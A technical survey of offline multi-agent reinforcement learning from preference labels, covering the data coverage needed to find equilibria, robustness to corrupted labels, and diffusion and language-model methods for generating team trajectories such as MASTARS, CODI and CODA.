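Cui and Du (2022) proved in *When is Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Game Solvable?* that when one player's gain is the other's loss, covering the equilibrium is not enough, and that covering all unilateral deviations from it is necessary and sufficient. Zhang and colleagues extended the analysis to preference labels and to general-sum games, in which the agents' interests may conflict only partly.

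Their theory assumes that rewards and transition probabilities are linear functions of known features ψ of the state and joint action. The uncertainty that a dataset leaves about a joint policy π is

U(π) = E [ Σ √(ψₕᵀ K⁻¹ ψₕ) + Σ √(ψₕᵀ Lₕ⁻¹ ψₕ) ]

where the expectation is over trajectories of π and the sums run over the steps h. The first sum measures uncertainty about rewards and the second measures uncertainty about transitions. The matrices K and Lₕ summarise the dataset's pairs of trajectories τ and τ′:

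K = λI + Σ (ψ(τ) − ψ(τ′))(ψ(τ) − ψ(τ′))ᵀ

Lₕ = λI + Σ (ψₕψₕᵀ + ψ′ₕψ′ₕᵀ)

Here ψ(τ) joins the features of all the steps in a trajectory end to end, and the reward term pads ψₕ with zeros to the same length. K uses differences because the labels give information only about differences in reward. If λ is 1 and every combination of state and joint action has its own feature, a combination that appears 99 times at some step adds 0.1 to the transition term, and one that never appears adds 1.

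Zhang and colleagues define three kinds of coverage of an equilibrium π\*. A smaller value means better coverage. The last column gives the number of joint actions the data must include in a one-step game with five agents and 11 actions each, if no agent randomises at the equilibrium.

| Coverage | Measure | Joint actions |
|---|---|---|
| Single-policy: the equilibrium itself | U(π\*) | 1 |
| Unilateral: any one agent may deviate | max U(πᵢ, π\*₋ᵢ) over all i and πᵢ | 51 |
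| Uniform: all joint policies | max U(π) over all π | 161,051 |

Their first theorem uses the two games above with the payoffs halved. It shows that, for any algorithm, there is a game and a dataset with single-policy coverage from which the algorithm gets no closer to equilibrium than a Nash gap of 0.5.

The paper's second theorem states that unilateral coverage is enough. The algorithm in the proof makes a cautious estimate of the Nash gap for every joint policy, using the lowest plausible value for what each agent gets under that policy and the highest plausible value for what the agent could get by deviating. It then picks the joint policy with the smallest estimate.

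In game 1, for example, suppose the learner knows that payoffs lie between 0 and 2 and has learned all except those for (B,B). At (A,A), an agent that switches drops from 1 to 0, so the estimated gap is 0. At (B,B), each agent might be getting 0 and could get 2 by switching, so the estimate is 4. The algorithm correctly picks (A,A) without any data on (B,B). If it had data only on (A,A) and (B,B), both estimates would be 2. Zhang and colleagues point out that this algorithm isn't computationally efficient, and they used a different one in their experiments.

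However, the reward term in U still measures uncertainty about absolute rewards, which no comparison can remove. With four outcomes, separate features and λ = 1, the term stays at 0.5 or more however many labels there are, so the theorem's bound can't shrink to zero. The main conclusions should still hold, since a measure based on reward differences would avoid the problem.

### Copying an equilibrium

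In a one-step game, a learner can simply copy recorded equilibrium play, but in longer games even a perfect copy can be exploitable.

Freihaut, Viano and colleagues (2025), in *Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data*, construct a zero-sum game with three states. In the first state, the second player alone chooses the next state. The second state pays nothing. In the third, the players play a guessing game that is worth 1 to the first player on average if both play well. At equilibrium, the second player always avoids the third state, so the recordings never show how the first player would act there. A learner that copies the first player has to guess how to act there. An opponent can therefore enter the third state, a move that would have lost against the original first player, and exploit the learner's mistakes.

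Freihaut and colleagues prove that no method that learns from fixed recordings can solve this problem in general, even with unlimited data. *Matching Multiple Experts* (Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr, 2026) shows that exact imitation recovers the equilibrium if the experts visit every state. The paper also identifies an exception for experts whose policies are best whatever the others do, like defecting in the prisoner's dilemma. For n such agents with a copying error of ε, the Nash gap is at most of order nε / (1 − γ)². With a discount factor γ of 0.99, this bound is of order 10,000nε, so the copy still has to be very accurate.

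Another solution is to let the learner query the expert for its actions in the states the learner reaches. Halving the Nash gap takes about four times as many queries with Freihaut and colleagues' new algorithm, and 256 times as many with the method from their earlier paper, *Learning Equilibria from Data* (2025). A foundation model can answer queries about any state, so it could replace the expert, but the guarantee would apply only if its answers were equilibrium play.

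All these results concern agents that others may exploit. If a designer controls a whole team that shares one reward, no member will deviate for its own gain, and copying a good team reproduces its results. Varied data can still help such a team, because a reward model needs to compare good trajectories with worse ones to learn what made the good ones good.

### Mixing experts, rookies and random agents

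Zhang and colleagues tested different mixtures of data on four tasks. They describe the tasks as general-sum games, but all four were cooperative in the form they used:

- Spread is the landmark-covering task from MAGPIE's experiments.
- In Reference, each of two agents has a target that only the other knows, so they have to communicate.
- In Overcooked, two agents cook and serve dishes in a small kitchen.
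- Tag normally sets three predators against a prey, but here the prey followed a fixed policy and only the predators learned.

The main learning algorithm was a value decomposition network, which added up the agents' predicted rewards, and the experiments measured returns rather than Nash gaps. They therefore don't test the theorems, although Zhang and colleagues present the results as confirmation. The experiments do show what kind of data helps a team.

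A script produced the labels by applying the Bradley–Terry formula to the true returns. Each dataset had 38,400 trajectories, or 960 in Overcooked, and ten times as many pairs. "Rookies" are agents from an earlier stage of training. The last two columns give the average returns.

| Dataset | Experts | Experts and one rookie | Rookies | Random agents | Reference | Overcooked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
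| Diversified | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | −18.9 ± 0.6 | 238.9 ± 3.5 |
| Mix-Unilateral | 50% | 25% | 0% | 25% | −18.8 ± 0.6 | 221.8 ± 26.7 |
| Mix-Expert | 75% | 0% | 0% | 25% | −18.8 ± 0.4 | 35.3 ± 55.2 |
| Pure-Expert | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | −29.0 ± 2.9 | 3.4 ± 7.2 |

In Reference, all of the improvement came from adding random agents. In Overcooked, the trajectories with one rookie made the largest difference, raising the return from 35 to 222. The mixture hardly mattered in Spread. In Tag, which requires precise movement, the share of expert data mattered more than variety.

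The Overcooked result fits the idea that data should show one agent failing at a time, but a team with one rookie is also a team of intermediate quality, which could also explain the result. Zhang and colleagues didn't test a dataset with 50% experts, 25% all-rookie teams and 25% random agents, which would have separated the two explanations.

The researchers also used each dataset to fit the reward model and to train the agents, so a higher return doesn't necessarily mean a better reward model. Their error measurements imply that in Reference, predicted and true rewards had a correlation of 0.4 to 0.5 when the model was fitted to the mixed datasets and about −0.2 when it was fitted to expert data alone. The reward model was therefore probably the problem there. In Overcooked, the correlation was close to zero for all the mixed datasets, including the one that led to a return of 239. Zhang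 and colleagues explain that a model can reward cooking a dish instead of serving it. The two rewards arrive at different steps but lead to much the same behaviour.

#### Smoothing the rewards

A label depends only on a trajectory's total reward, so a reward model can put the whole total on one step. Zhang and colleagues discourage this by adding a term to the loss:

(α / variance of the predicted rewards) × Σ (rₕ − rₕ₊₁)²

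For a total of 3 over three steps, the sum is 0 if each step gets 1 and 9 if the last step gets all 3. Smoothing raised the return from −21.9 to −18.9 in Reference and from −22.2 to −20.8 in Spread. It made little difference in Overcooked and slightly lowered the return in Tag, from 30.8 to 28.9. In both Overcooked and Tag, the true reward arrives at single moments, such as catching the prey, so a smooth reward doesn't match it.

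#### Penalising unfamiliar actions

The agents' reward also includes a penalty, β log π_b(s, a), where π_b is a model of the behaviour in the dataset. The penalty is 2.3β for a joint action with 10% probability under this model and 4.6β for one with 1% probability. The table shows the average returns over ten runs with the diversified dataset.

| β | Spread | Tag | Reference | Overcooked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
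| 0 | −22.6 | 4.1 | −19.7 | 0.0 |
| 0.1 | −22.0 | 4.3 | −19.4 | 0.0 |
| 1 | −20.8 | 11.0 | −18.9 | 149.5 |
| 10 | −20.5 | 28.9 | −18.3 | 238.9 |
| 100 | −20.4 | 29.5 | −18.5 | 240.0 |

Without the penalty, the agents in Overcooked never scored. The penalty cannot exceed 10 per step, so at β = 10 every joint action with a probability below 37% gets the full penalty, and at β = 100 every joint action below 90% does. The best settings therefore strongly favour joint actions that are predictable from the data. This reduces the learned reward's influence and may explain how agents succeeded in Overcooked with such inaccurate rewards.

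The method didn't scale well. In Spread with seven agents, those trained on the Mix-Unilateral data had an average return of −25.5 each, which was worse than the −23.6 for agents that acted at random.

### Coverage around a known policy

To check whether a dataset covers the unilateral deviations from an equilibrium, a designer would already have to know the equilibrium that the data is meant to help find. *Fast Rates in α-Potential Games via Regularized Mirror Descent* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) avoids this circularity by requiring coverage of the deviations from a known reference policy instead. The agents' objective includes a penalty for moving away from that policy, and this penalty replaces explicit caution about unfamiliar actions.

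This kind of dataset is easy to produce on purpose. In each record, one agent chosen at random takes a random action while the others follow the reference policy. With five agents and 11 actions each, any joint action is then at most 55 times as likely under a unilateral deviation as in the data. If all five agents acted at random, that ratio could be as high as 161,051.

With ten times as many records, the guarantee's error bound also falls to a tenth, compared with about a third in standard results for offline games. *Pessimism-Free Offline Learning in General-Sum Games via KL Regularization* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) extends the approach to general-sum games, but its bound also contains the factor exp(ηm) for m agents, where a larger η means a weaker penalty. With five agents, the factor is 148 at η = 1 and 72 billion at η = 5. A useful guarantee therefore requires agents to stay close to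 the reference policy, and the equilibrium they find is for the game with the penalty, which may differ from the original game's equilibrium. Both papers use rewards instead of preference labels and analyse one-step games.

In large games, datasets cannot provide even unilateral coverage. *Conservative Equilibrium Discovery in Offline Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore chooses, among the joint policies that seem close to equilibrium, those for which the data give more certainty. Hidden information, such as a player's cards, can also change which data a learner needs, because it changes the equilibrium. *Pessimistic Minimax Learning for Public-Private Information Games under Unilateral Coverage* (2026) proves that the resulting difference in coverage can grow with the number of private types a player may have.

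Language models are an extreme case because their actions are whole responses. For the preference models described earlier, Ye and colleagues' offline guarantee requires data that cover the target model's responses paired with those of every possible rival. They expect such coverage to fail for long responses. In an earlier training run they cite, the average ratio between a response's probability under the trained model and under the original one exceeded exp(25), or about 72 billion. A fixed dataset is unlikely to cover such a large change, which is consistent with MAPL's generally better results with pairs collected during training.

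### When some of the preference data are wrong

The theory so far assumes that labels follow the Bradley–Terry formula. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) allows an attacker to inspect the whole dataset and change up to a fraction ε of it in any way, including the trajectories and the agents' labels. The same model can describe a faulty judge if the judge's errors, beyond the formula's normal randomness, affect at most a fraction ε of the data.

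With n agents and m pairs, the Nash gap grows roughly as follows, leaving out other constants and the error from stopping the optimisation early:

- with uniform coverage, nε + n/√m;
- with unilateral coverage, n√ε + n/√m.

If 1% of the data is corrupt, ε is 0.01 and √ε is 0.1. Reducing the corrupt share from 4% to 1% cuts the error caused by corruption to about a quarter with uniform coverage, but only to half with unilateral coverage.

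The difference comes from how well the clean data determine the rewards. Nika and colleagues first fit each agent's reward model with a method that limits the influence of corrupt pairs. The fitted model is close to the true reward everywhere under uniform coverage, but under unilateral coverage, quite different reward functions may explain the labels almost equally well. The algorithm therefore looks for the one that makes the Nash gap largest, then chooses a joint policy whose gap is small even under that reward. Their coverage condition compares differences between trajectories, so it avoids the problem with absolute rewards in Zhang and colleagues' measure.

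Data on deviations are vulnerable because only a few pairs cover each deviation. If 1,000 pairs cover 50 possible deviations evenly, each deviation has 20 pairs. An attacker who controls 2% of the data can then reverse every label about one deviation and make a bad joint policy look stable. A judge that consistently mislabels one kind of deviation would do the same damage.

Uniform coverage may help less in practice than the formulas imply. Its full bound also contains a factor of at least exp(H), where H is the number of steps. For the 26-step episodes that Zhang and colleagues used in three of their tasks, exp(H) is about 200 billion. The bound for unilateral coverage instead contains H to the power of 2.5, which is about 3,400. For long trajectories, the bound for uniform coverage is therefore useful only if almost none of the data is corrupt.

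Both algorithms also take too long to run, because they search through all joint policies. Nika and colleagues' third algorithm finds a weaker solution, a coarse correlated equilibrium, in which a shared signal may coordinate the agents and no agent gains by deciding in advance to ignore it. It is much faster and keeps the √ε dependence under unilateral coverage. Nobody has yet determined whether any method can do better than √ε with that coverage, or tested these algorithms in experiments.

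### What a generator has to produce

To recognise an equilibrium, a learner needs trajectories in which one agent behaves differently while the others keep their policies. A generator must therefore produce these as well as examples of successful teamwork, and pair each with the original trajectory. Each agent's label for a pair then shows how the change affected that agent.

Some of these deviations should be failures, like those of the rookie among experts. But failures alone would misrepresent the prisoner's dilemma, where the important deviation from mutual cooperation is a defection that benefits the defector. A language model asked for examples of good cooperation would probably omit this defection, and one asked for examples of mistakes might omit it too. Purely random deviations are easy to generate but may miss the profitable ones in long games, where exploiting a partner can take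 many correct steps in a row.

Single-agent deviations from one joint policy also can't show whether a better equilibrium exists elsewhere. In the earlier coordination game, data on deviations from (B,B) would correctly show that it is an equilibrium, but would give a learner no evidence for switching to the better equilibrium, (A,A). The generator therefore has to start from several joint policies and vary one agent at a time around each.

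When a generator changes one agent's actions in a trajectory, the other agents must respond according to their policies rather than repeat their recorded actions. If one of two robots carrying a table suddenly stops, its partner will react, perhaps by stopping too. A trajectory in which the partner walks on as before shows a combination that the partner's policy would never produce, so a label on it is little help in judging whether stopping was a good choice. This limits what a generator can achieve by editing recordings, whether a diffusion model adds variants of them or a language model rewrites one agent's actions, because each edit requires working out how the other agents would have responded.

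## Generating joint trajectories with diffusion models

If a generator changes what one agent does, it also has to produce believable reactions from the others. Diffusion models can learn these reactions from recordings of the whole group. The methods below are for small-network agents that work as a team. The methods' datasets include rewards from the environment, and only CODI also uses labels from a language model.

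### From noise to a trajectory

A diffusion model treats a trajectory as a grid of numbers, like the pixels of an image. Each column is a time step and each row is a measurement, such as the first agent's horizontal position. Training repeats three steps:

1. Take a recorded segment x₀ and choose a noise level k at random.
2. Mix the segment with random noise ε using the formula xₖ = √ᾱₖ · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱₖ) · ε, where ᾱₖ falls from almost 1 to almost 0 as the noise level rises.
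3. Let a neural network predict ε from the mixture, and adjust the network to reduce the squared error.

Suppose the segment contains a position of 0.8, the noise is −0.5 and ᾱₖ is 0.64. The mixture is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.6 × (−0.5) = 0.34. Correctly predicting the noise recovers the original position, since (0.34 + 0.3) / 0.8 = 0.8. When there is a lot of noise, the network can't recover the original exactly, and its prediction depends on what trajectories in the dataset usually look like.

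To generate a trajectory, the algorithm starts from a grid of pure noise. The network predicts the noise, and the algorithm removes part of it, adds a little fresh noise and repeats. *MASTARS* (2026) uses 200 such steps.

Guidance can also steer the generator toward high returns. During training, the network receives each segment's return as an extra input, which the algorithm sometimes leaves out. During generation, the network makes one prediction with a high return as input and one with no return, and the algorithm exaggerates the difference between them. If the network predicts 0.3 for some number with the return and 0.5 without it, a guidance weight of 1 gives 2 × 0.3 − 0.5 = 0.1.

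A diffusion model that generates joint trajectories usually learns only from the task's own data, unlike a foundation model. *Deep Generative Models for Offline Policy Learning* (Chen, Ganguly and colleagues, 2024) describes generative models as learning a dataset's distribution and producing new data with similar characteristics. MASTARS had 2,000 recorded episodes of 25 steps for each of its simplest tasks. Training its 64-million-parameter generator on one of these tasks took 2 hours and 20 minutes on a single graphics card. A language model might have learned in training that two people carrying a table should walk at the same speed, but this kind of generator can only learn that from the recordings.

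### Filling in actions and rewards

MASTARS and several earlier methods generate only what the agents observe. Actions change more abruptly than observations and are often choices from a list, which makes them harder to generate by removing noise. Three smaller networks, fitted to the same dataset, do the rest:

- An inverse dynamics model infers each action from two successive observations.
- A reward model predicts the team's reward.
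- A transition model predicts the next observation from the current one and the inferred action.

The transition model filters generated trajectories. Suppose a robot in a generated trajectory moves from position 2 to position 5 in one step, although it can move at most 1. The inverse dynamics model might infer that the robot moved forward at full speed. The transition model would then predict position 3, which is 2 away from the generated position. The system rejects the trajectory if this error is large enough.

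MASTARS averages this error over all agents and steps. With three agents, eight steps and a threshold of 0.01, a segment can pass with an error of about 0.2 in a single transition if all the others are perfect. *Efficient Multi-Agent Offline Coordination via Diffusion-Based Trajectory Stitching* (Yuan, Bian and colleagues, 2025) introduces MADiTS, which checks every step and cuts the segment off at the first large error.

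### Three agents and three landmarks

MASTARS illustrates the main difficulty with Spread, the task in which three agents must each reach a different landmark without colliding. An agent's observation includes its own position and speed, and the positions of the landmarks and the other agents relative to itself. A generated trajectory therefore contains three versions of each landmark's position at every step, and they should all agree. Using the same underlying diffusion model, the MASTARS researchers compared three ways of generating the agents' paths:

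- Independently, with each agent's path based only on its own current observation. The agents often collided.
- Jointly, with all three paths produced at once. There were fewer collisions, but the generator copied the faults of its data, such as two agents heading for the same landmark.
- One after another, with each path taking the earlier ones into account. The paths were varied and free of collisions, but the landmarks moved during the episode.

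The paper calls this a trade-off between diversity, coordination and coherence. Diversity means behaviour not already in the dataset, coordination means the agents' actions fit together, and coherence means all the observations could come from one world. A dataset needs all three. A learner gains little from copies of existing data, and agents trained on data in which the landmarks move can't learn to reach them reliably.

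MASTARS aims to keep the variety of one-after-another generation while holding the world still. The researchers measured the generated data for three small simulated tasks, using the real simulator to check the physics:

| Generator | Steps with a collision | Disagreement about landmarks | Steps that break the simulator's rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| MADiff | 13.3% | 0.088 | 14.2% |
| INS | 16.7% | not applicable | 93.0% |
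| MADiTS | 33.2% | 0.078 | 19.0% |
| MASTARS | 8.4% | 0.039 | 2.0% |

In real recordings, the disagreement is 0. The comparison somewhat favours MASTARS because its filter was stricter, with thresholds between 0.001 and 0.01. MADiff and MADiTS had thresholds of 0.01 to 0.04 because too few of their trajectories would otherwise have been accepted.

### Earlier generators

*MADiff* (2023) gives each agent its own part of the network and links the parts through attention, a mechanism that learns how much each agent's features should influence another's. This design is an alternative to treating agents separately, which loses coordination, or merging them into one large agent. Merging them in a fixed order makes the network treat interchangeable agents differently and connects every agent to every other, even if only a few interact. *MADiff* was originally designed to choose actions, and later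 researchers reused it to generate data.

A generator that imitates its dataset well also imitates any poor teamwork in it. *Diffusion-based Episodes Augmentation for Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Oh et al., 2024) tries to correct this with a method called EAQ. It adds a row to the grid containing the total reward still to come, and one part of its loss pushes the generated numbers in that row towards the highest value in the current batch of training data. In battles between two teams of three marines, the agents all attacked the same enemy, a good tactic, more often in EAQ's data than in the original data. Training on the extra episodes raised the normalised return in StarCraft by 17.3% with medium-quality data and 12.9% with poor data. However, the generator could also lower this part of the loss by writing larger numbers in the row without improving the behaviour, and only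 the part of the loss that rewards resemblance to real episodes discourages this.

*INS* (Fu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) addresses the distortions that appear when a generator ignores interactions between agents. Because most agents interact with only a few others at a time, it uses sparse attention, which keeps only some of the links between agents. *INS* generates single transitions instead of trajectories, so its data can't show how a plan develops over several steps.

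MADiTS was designed for datasets that mix good and bad play. It generates high-return segments, removes the parts that fail its filter, and then estimates each agent's contribution from how strongly the predicted team reward depends on that agent's observations and actions. It regenerates the weakest agents' trajectories while keeping the others fixed, then joins the resulting segments. Yuan and colleagues tested it on recordings in which one agent acted at random throughout the episode and the whole team sometimes did so for a few steps. On small simulated tasks, the average score rose from 27.0 to 45.8, compared with 53.2 for data without the random behaviour. In StarCraft, the win rate rose from 65% to 82%, compared with 87% for data without the random behaviour.

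These gains depended partly on the deliberate damage. When the MASTARS researchers used ordinary datasets for small tasks like these, all three learning algorithms scored lower on average with MADiTS's data than with MADiff's. Yuan and colleagues also expect difficulties when rewards are very sparse or the data contain hardly any good teamwork.

#### A language model labels the best agent

If every recording in a dataset has one expert and several weak teammates, a generator trained on it has no examples of a full team of experts. *Boosting Offline MARL under Imbalanced Datasets via Compositional Diffusion Models* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) introduces CODI, which splits the task of generating such a team into parts. GPT-4o-mini labels the best agent in each of less than 10% of the segments, based on written descriptions. A small network is trained on these labels and then labels the rest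 of the dataset.

The diffusion model then learns what segments look like when a particular agent is good. During generation, CODI adds up the effects of the labels:

ε_combined = ε + Σ wᵢ (εᵢ − ε)

Here ε is the noise prediction without labels, εᵢ is the prediction conditioned on a high return and the label "agent i is good", and wᵢ is the weight of that label. On datasets with only one expert per team, CODI closed 63% of the gap between agents trained on the original data and a team of experts.

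Adding up the labels works if one agent's good play fits with another's. In the coordination game, however, recordings might show the first agent doing well by choosing A with a partner who chose A, and the second doing well by choosing B with a partner who chose B. Combining these two choices gives (A,B), which earns the team nothing.

### How MASTARS generates a team's trajectory

MASTARS starts from a recorded eight-step segment and regenerates part of each agent's path. A value function uses each agent's observation at each step to estimate how much more reward the team will collect. The step with the highest estimate is that agent's subgoal. MASTARS keeps the agent's path up to the subgoal and regenerates the rest.

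Suppose the subgoals of the green, blue and red agents are at steps 6, 4 and 2. MASTARS then keeps 12 of the 24 agent-steps and regenerates the other 12. It starts with the agent whose subgoal is latest, so the order is green, blue, red. Red has the most steps to regenerate, and going last lets it adapt to both of the others.

MASTARS makes one pass for each agent:

1. A mask marks what is still open. In the first pass, this is the end of all three paths.
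2. The diffusion model fills in the open parts by inpainting, a technique for restoring missing areas of an image. At every denoising step, the algorithm overwrites the fixed parts with the known values, mixed with the right amount of noise, so that the new parts develop in agreement with them.
3. MASTARS keeps green's new path and discards the provisional paths for blue and red, which were needed only to give green plausible teammates.
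4. In the second pass, green's whole path is fixed and MASTARS keeps blue's new path. In the third, only red's remains open.

After the last pass, the inverse dynamics and reward models add actions and rewards, and the transition model decides whether to accept the segment.

The repeated overwriting keeps the landmarks still because the fixed parts already show where the landmarks are. Keeping the first part of each path also saves time. It cut the share of candidates the filter rejected from 63% to 38%, and the time needed to collect 1,000 accepted segments from 328 seconds to 195.

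But the same design prevents agents from reacting to each other as a counterfactual trajectory requires. In the example, red may do something new from step 3 onwards, while green's recorded path stays fixed until step 6, so green is still responding to what red did in the original recording. The result may be a good example of teamwork, but it doesn't show what would have happened if red had changed its behaviour, so it doesn't provide unilateral coverage.

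The choice of subgoals also has a credit assignment problem. The value function learns from the team's reward, so it gives an idle agent high estimated values whenever its teammates are about to succeed. MASTARS may therefore keep the agent's idle steps as good behaviour.

### Gains from MASTARS

The MASTARS experiments used three offline algorithms to train agents. CFCQL lowers the estimated value of actions that are rare in the data, MATD3+BC keeps the policy close to the recorded actions, and OMAR uses cautious value estimates to search for better actions. SMAC-v2 is a version of the StarCraft benchmark with random teams and starting positions. The table shows the average score or win rate for each dataset. "Best other generator" means the highest average among the four alternatives tested.

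| Benchmark | Algorithm | Original data | Best other generator | MASTARS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small simulations (score) | CFCQL | 33.4 | 42.3 | 44.5 |
| Small simulations (score) | OMAR | 29.4 | 32.9 | 40.8 |
| Small simulations (score) | MATD3+BC | 28.4 | 34.9 | 38.0 |
| SMAC (wins) | CFCQL | 64% | 71% | 84% |
| SMAC (wins) | OMAR | 60% | 75% | 86% |
| SMAC-v2 (wins) | CFCQL | 21% | 34% | 50% |
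| SMAC-v2 (wins) | OMAR | 16% | 18% | 45% |

MASTARS came first in every row, which is good evidence that its data help. Its largest relative gains, on SMAC-v2, are less impressive than they look because the agents trained on its data still won less often than the teams in the recordings, which won 53% of their battles on average. The generated data therefore mostly made up for what the learning algorithms had lost relative to those teams.

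MASTARS also added surprisingly little new data. For the small simulations, it added 1,000 eight-step segments to 50,000 recorded steps. On average, only 44% of each segment was new, so about 3,500 new steps raised the scores by a third or more. A comparison that added 1,000 recorded segments with high returns instead would show how much of the gain requires generation.

The variation between runs is hard to judge. The paper describes five runs per result, and five win rates between 0 and 1 can't have a standard deviation above 0.55. Two of MASTARS's SMAC-v2 results have a reported standard deviation of 0.71, so at least those two figures must be wrong or come from fewer runs.

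#### Which parts matter

The researchers removed or changed one part of MASTARS at a time and averaged the scores on the small simulations across the three algorithms. Training on the original data alone gave an average score of 30.6.

| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Full method | 41.1 |
| Without inpainting | 37.3 |
| Agents in reverse order | 35.2 |
| Without one-after-another generation | 34.6 |
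| Without subgoals | 33.3 |
| Agents in random order | 32.9 |

Every part of the method seems to help, although the version without subgoals used a looser filter on four of the nine datasets, which may explain some of its drop in performance. The results for the agent order are odd. If it helps to leave the agent with the most to regenerate until last, reversing the order should hurt performance most, but a random order did worse than both the reverse order and dropping sequential generation. The chosen order may work well for some other reason, or the differences may be partly noise.

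Random errors of up to 20% in the value function's estimates lowered the average score to between 34.5 and 35.4. Errors of up to 30% in the predicted rewards did less harm, lowering the score to 37.4 at worst.

Generating the agents one after another becomes slow in large teams. A candidate segment took 0.12 seconds to generate with three agents and 8.3 seconds with 25. In the 25-agent battle, MASTARS's data still led to a win rate of 87%, compared with 70% for the original data.

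### Data that keep up with the agents

All the generators described so far produce their data once, before the agents train. The teammates in the data therefore still behave as they did in the recordings, even after the agents have learned to behave differently. *CODA* (Hedman, Tessera and colleagues, 2026) shows that this mismatch can ruin coordination even if the dataset covers every joint action.

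In their simplest example, two agents each choose a number between −1 and 1, and the team's reward is the product of the two numbers. The best choices are (1, 1) and (−1, −1). Many offline algorithms evaluate an agent's new action alongside the teammate's recorded actions. Suppose the second agent's recorded numbers average 0.2 and the first agent's average −0.1. The first agent then learns to increase its number, because its partner's is positive on average, and the second learns to decrease its own. They reach (1, −1), where the reward is −1, the worst possible. If each agent learned from its partner's current number instead, they would almost always reach one of the two best choices.

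*CODA* therefore generates new data throughout training and steers it towards actions that the current policies would take. The probability of generating a trajectory is proportional to

p_data(τ) · Π π(aₜ | oₜ)^λ

where p_data is the distribution of the recordings, π the current joint policy, and λ the strength of the steering. If two trajectories are equally common in the recordings and the current policies would choose their actions with probabilities 0.4 and 0.1, the generator produces them in a ratio of 4 to 1 at λ = 1.

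In the multiplication game, *CODA*'s agents learned to coordinate and reached the best reward, while agents trained on the original data or on data from a generator without steering did not. Results were mixed on a simulated running robot with two agents. Hedman and colleagues found the clearest gains with datasets that included some expert play, but with poor data, a generator without steering did better. Steering may stop helping because multiplying by π can't make a trajectory likely if nothing like it appears in the recordings. As the agents improve, their behavior moves further from anything in a poor dataset.

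#### Practising in a learned world

A world model solves the problem of stale teammates more directly. It learns to predict the next state and the reward from the current state and all the agents' actions, so the agents can practise in it as they would in a simulator. When one agent tries something new, its teammates respond with their current policies. A designer could also use the model to generate unilateral deviations.

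*A Model-Based Solution to the Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Coordination Problem* (Barde, Foerster and colleagues, 2023) applies this idea to offline teams with a method called MOMA-PPO. It divides coordination into two parts. The agents must first settle on one of several good strategies, such as keeping to one side of a corridor, and then adjust their behaviour to carry it out well. Both steps require agents to adapt to each other, which fixed recordings don't allow.

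More recent work combines world models with ideas from diffusion. *Revisiting Multi-Agent World Modeling from a Diffusion-Inspired Perspective* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents a model that takes in the agents' actions one at a time. Each action reduces uncertainty about the next state, much as a denoising step removes some noise. On simulated control tasks, the model achieved higher returns than earlier world models and needed fewer interactions with the environment.

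The main weakness of world models is that errors build up, because each prediction starts from the previous predicted state. If 2% of predicted steps are impossible, only about 60% of 25-step practice episodes contain none, and everything after the first impossible step is suspect. *CODA* and MASTARS avoid this by generating all the steps of a segment together. Hedman and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches, so that a world model could extend the data beyond the recordings.

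### What the filter can't catch

The filter's transition model is trained on the same recordings as the generator, so both can make the same mistake. Suppose that in the recordings, two robots carrying a table always matched speeds and the table never tipped over. A generator that combines their paths in new ways might produce a trajectory in which one robot walks fast, the other walks slowly and the table stays level. The transition model was trained only on level tables, so it would probably also predict a level table, and the filter would accept the trajectory. The reward model might then give it a high reward, and the agents would learn that mismatched speeds are safe.

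This problem gets worse as the generated data become more varied. The MASTARS paper measures how far trajectories are from what the diffusion model learned, and counts a larger distance as evidence of diversity. The distance was 0.101 for MASTARS, 0.086 for MADiff and 0.045 for the original data. Both useful new behaviour and errors increase this distance, and the transition model is least reliable for trajectories unlike its training data.

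Another gap is that MASTARS checks agents separately, because its transition model takes in one agent's observation and action at a time. Two agents' paths can each look plausible but contradict each other, for example if both agents pick up the same object. MADiTS's transition model takes in all the observations and actions together, so it could detect such a contradiction if the recordings contain enough similar situations.

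Chance events cause a different kind of error. If a ball bounces left half the time and right half the time, a model trained to minimise squared error predicts that the ball will go straight ahead. The filter may then reject both real outcomes and accept one that never happens. A looser threshold would let the real outcomes through, along with more mistakes.

The filter also checks only the environment's dynamics, so even with a perfect transition model it would accept a trajectory in which a partner reacts in a way its policy never would.

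The most direct way to find these errors is to repeat a sample of the generated steps in the real environment. MASTARS could do this because its tasks were simulations. The 2.0% of steps that broke the rules had all passed the filter. If such steps occur independently, about 13% of the eight-step segments contain at least one. For a warehouse or a road junction, a similar check would require real trials, which offline learning is meant to avoid, although a small sample might be enough to estimate the error rate.

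## Generating trajectories with language models

A language model can draw on its general training to produce trajectories before any agent has acted, unlike a diffusion model trained only on recordings. It can write a plan and code that a simulator runs, edit a recorded trajectory, or play one or more participants in a conversation.

With multiple agents, these methods differ mainly in what determines the other agents' reactions. When a simulator runs the code, the reactions come from whatever controls those agents. When a language model edits a recording, nothing makes the other agents react to the edit. When the model generates a conversation, it writes their responses itself.

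### Plans and code that run in a simulator

Early in preference learning, a robot moves almost at random. A judge that compares two trajectories in which the arm never gets near the door has little reason to prefer either. PRIMT, the robotics system whose labels an earlier section described, therefore has a language model supply better examples before training starts:

1. The model writes a plan for the task, such as approaching an object, gripping it and lifting it.
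2. It turns each step of the plan into code that moves the robot.
3. The simulator runs the code from different starting positions and with different settings, such as the height from which the gripper approaches.

The simulator produces the movements, so they obey its physics. PRIMT keeps attempts that fail at the task because it uses them for comparison, not imitation. An attempt that reaches the handle without opening the door is still better than random movement, and the judges label it like any other trajectory. Wang and colleagues contrast this with RL-SaLLM-F, in which a language model writes an improved trajectory directly as numbers and the system treats it as better. That method learned slowly at first on tasks with many measurements and controls, where good movements are hard to write down number by number.

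In PRIMT's tests, which all used a single robot, the judges answered "undecided" more often without the generated examples. The robot also learned more slowly at first, but it reached a similar final success rate. The evidence for learning speed comes from two tasks with five runs each, which Wang and colleagues published as curves without numerical values.

*BLAZER* (2025) trains language models to control robots, using data that language models generate. It applies a stricter check, based on whether the whole task succeeded. This suits imitation, because a failed example would teach the wrong behaviour.

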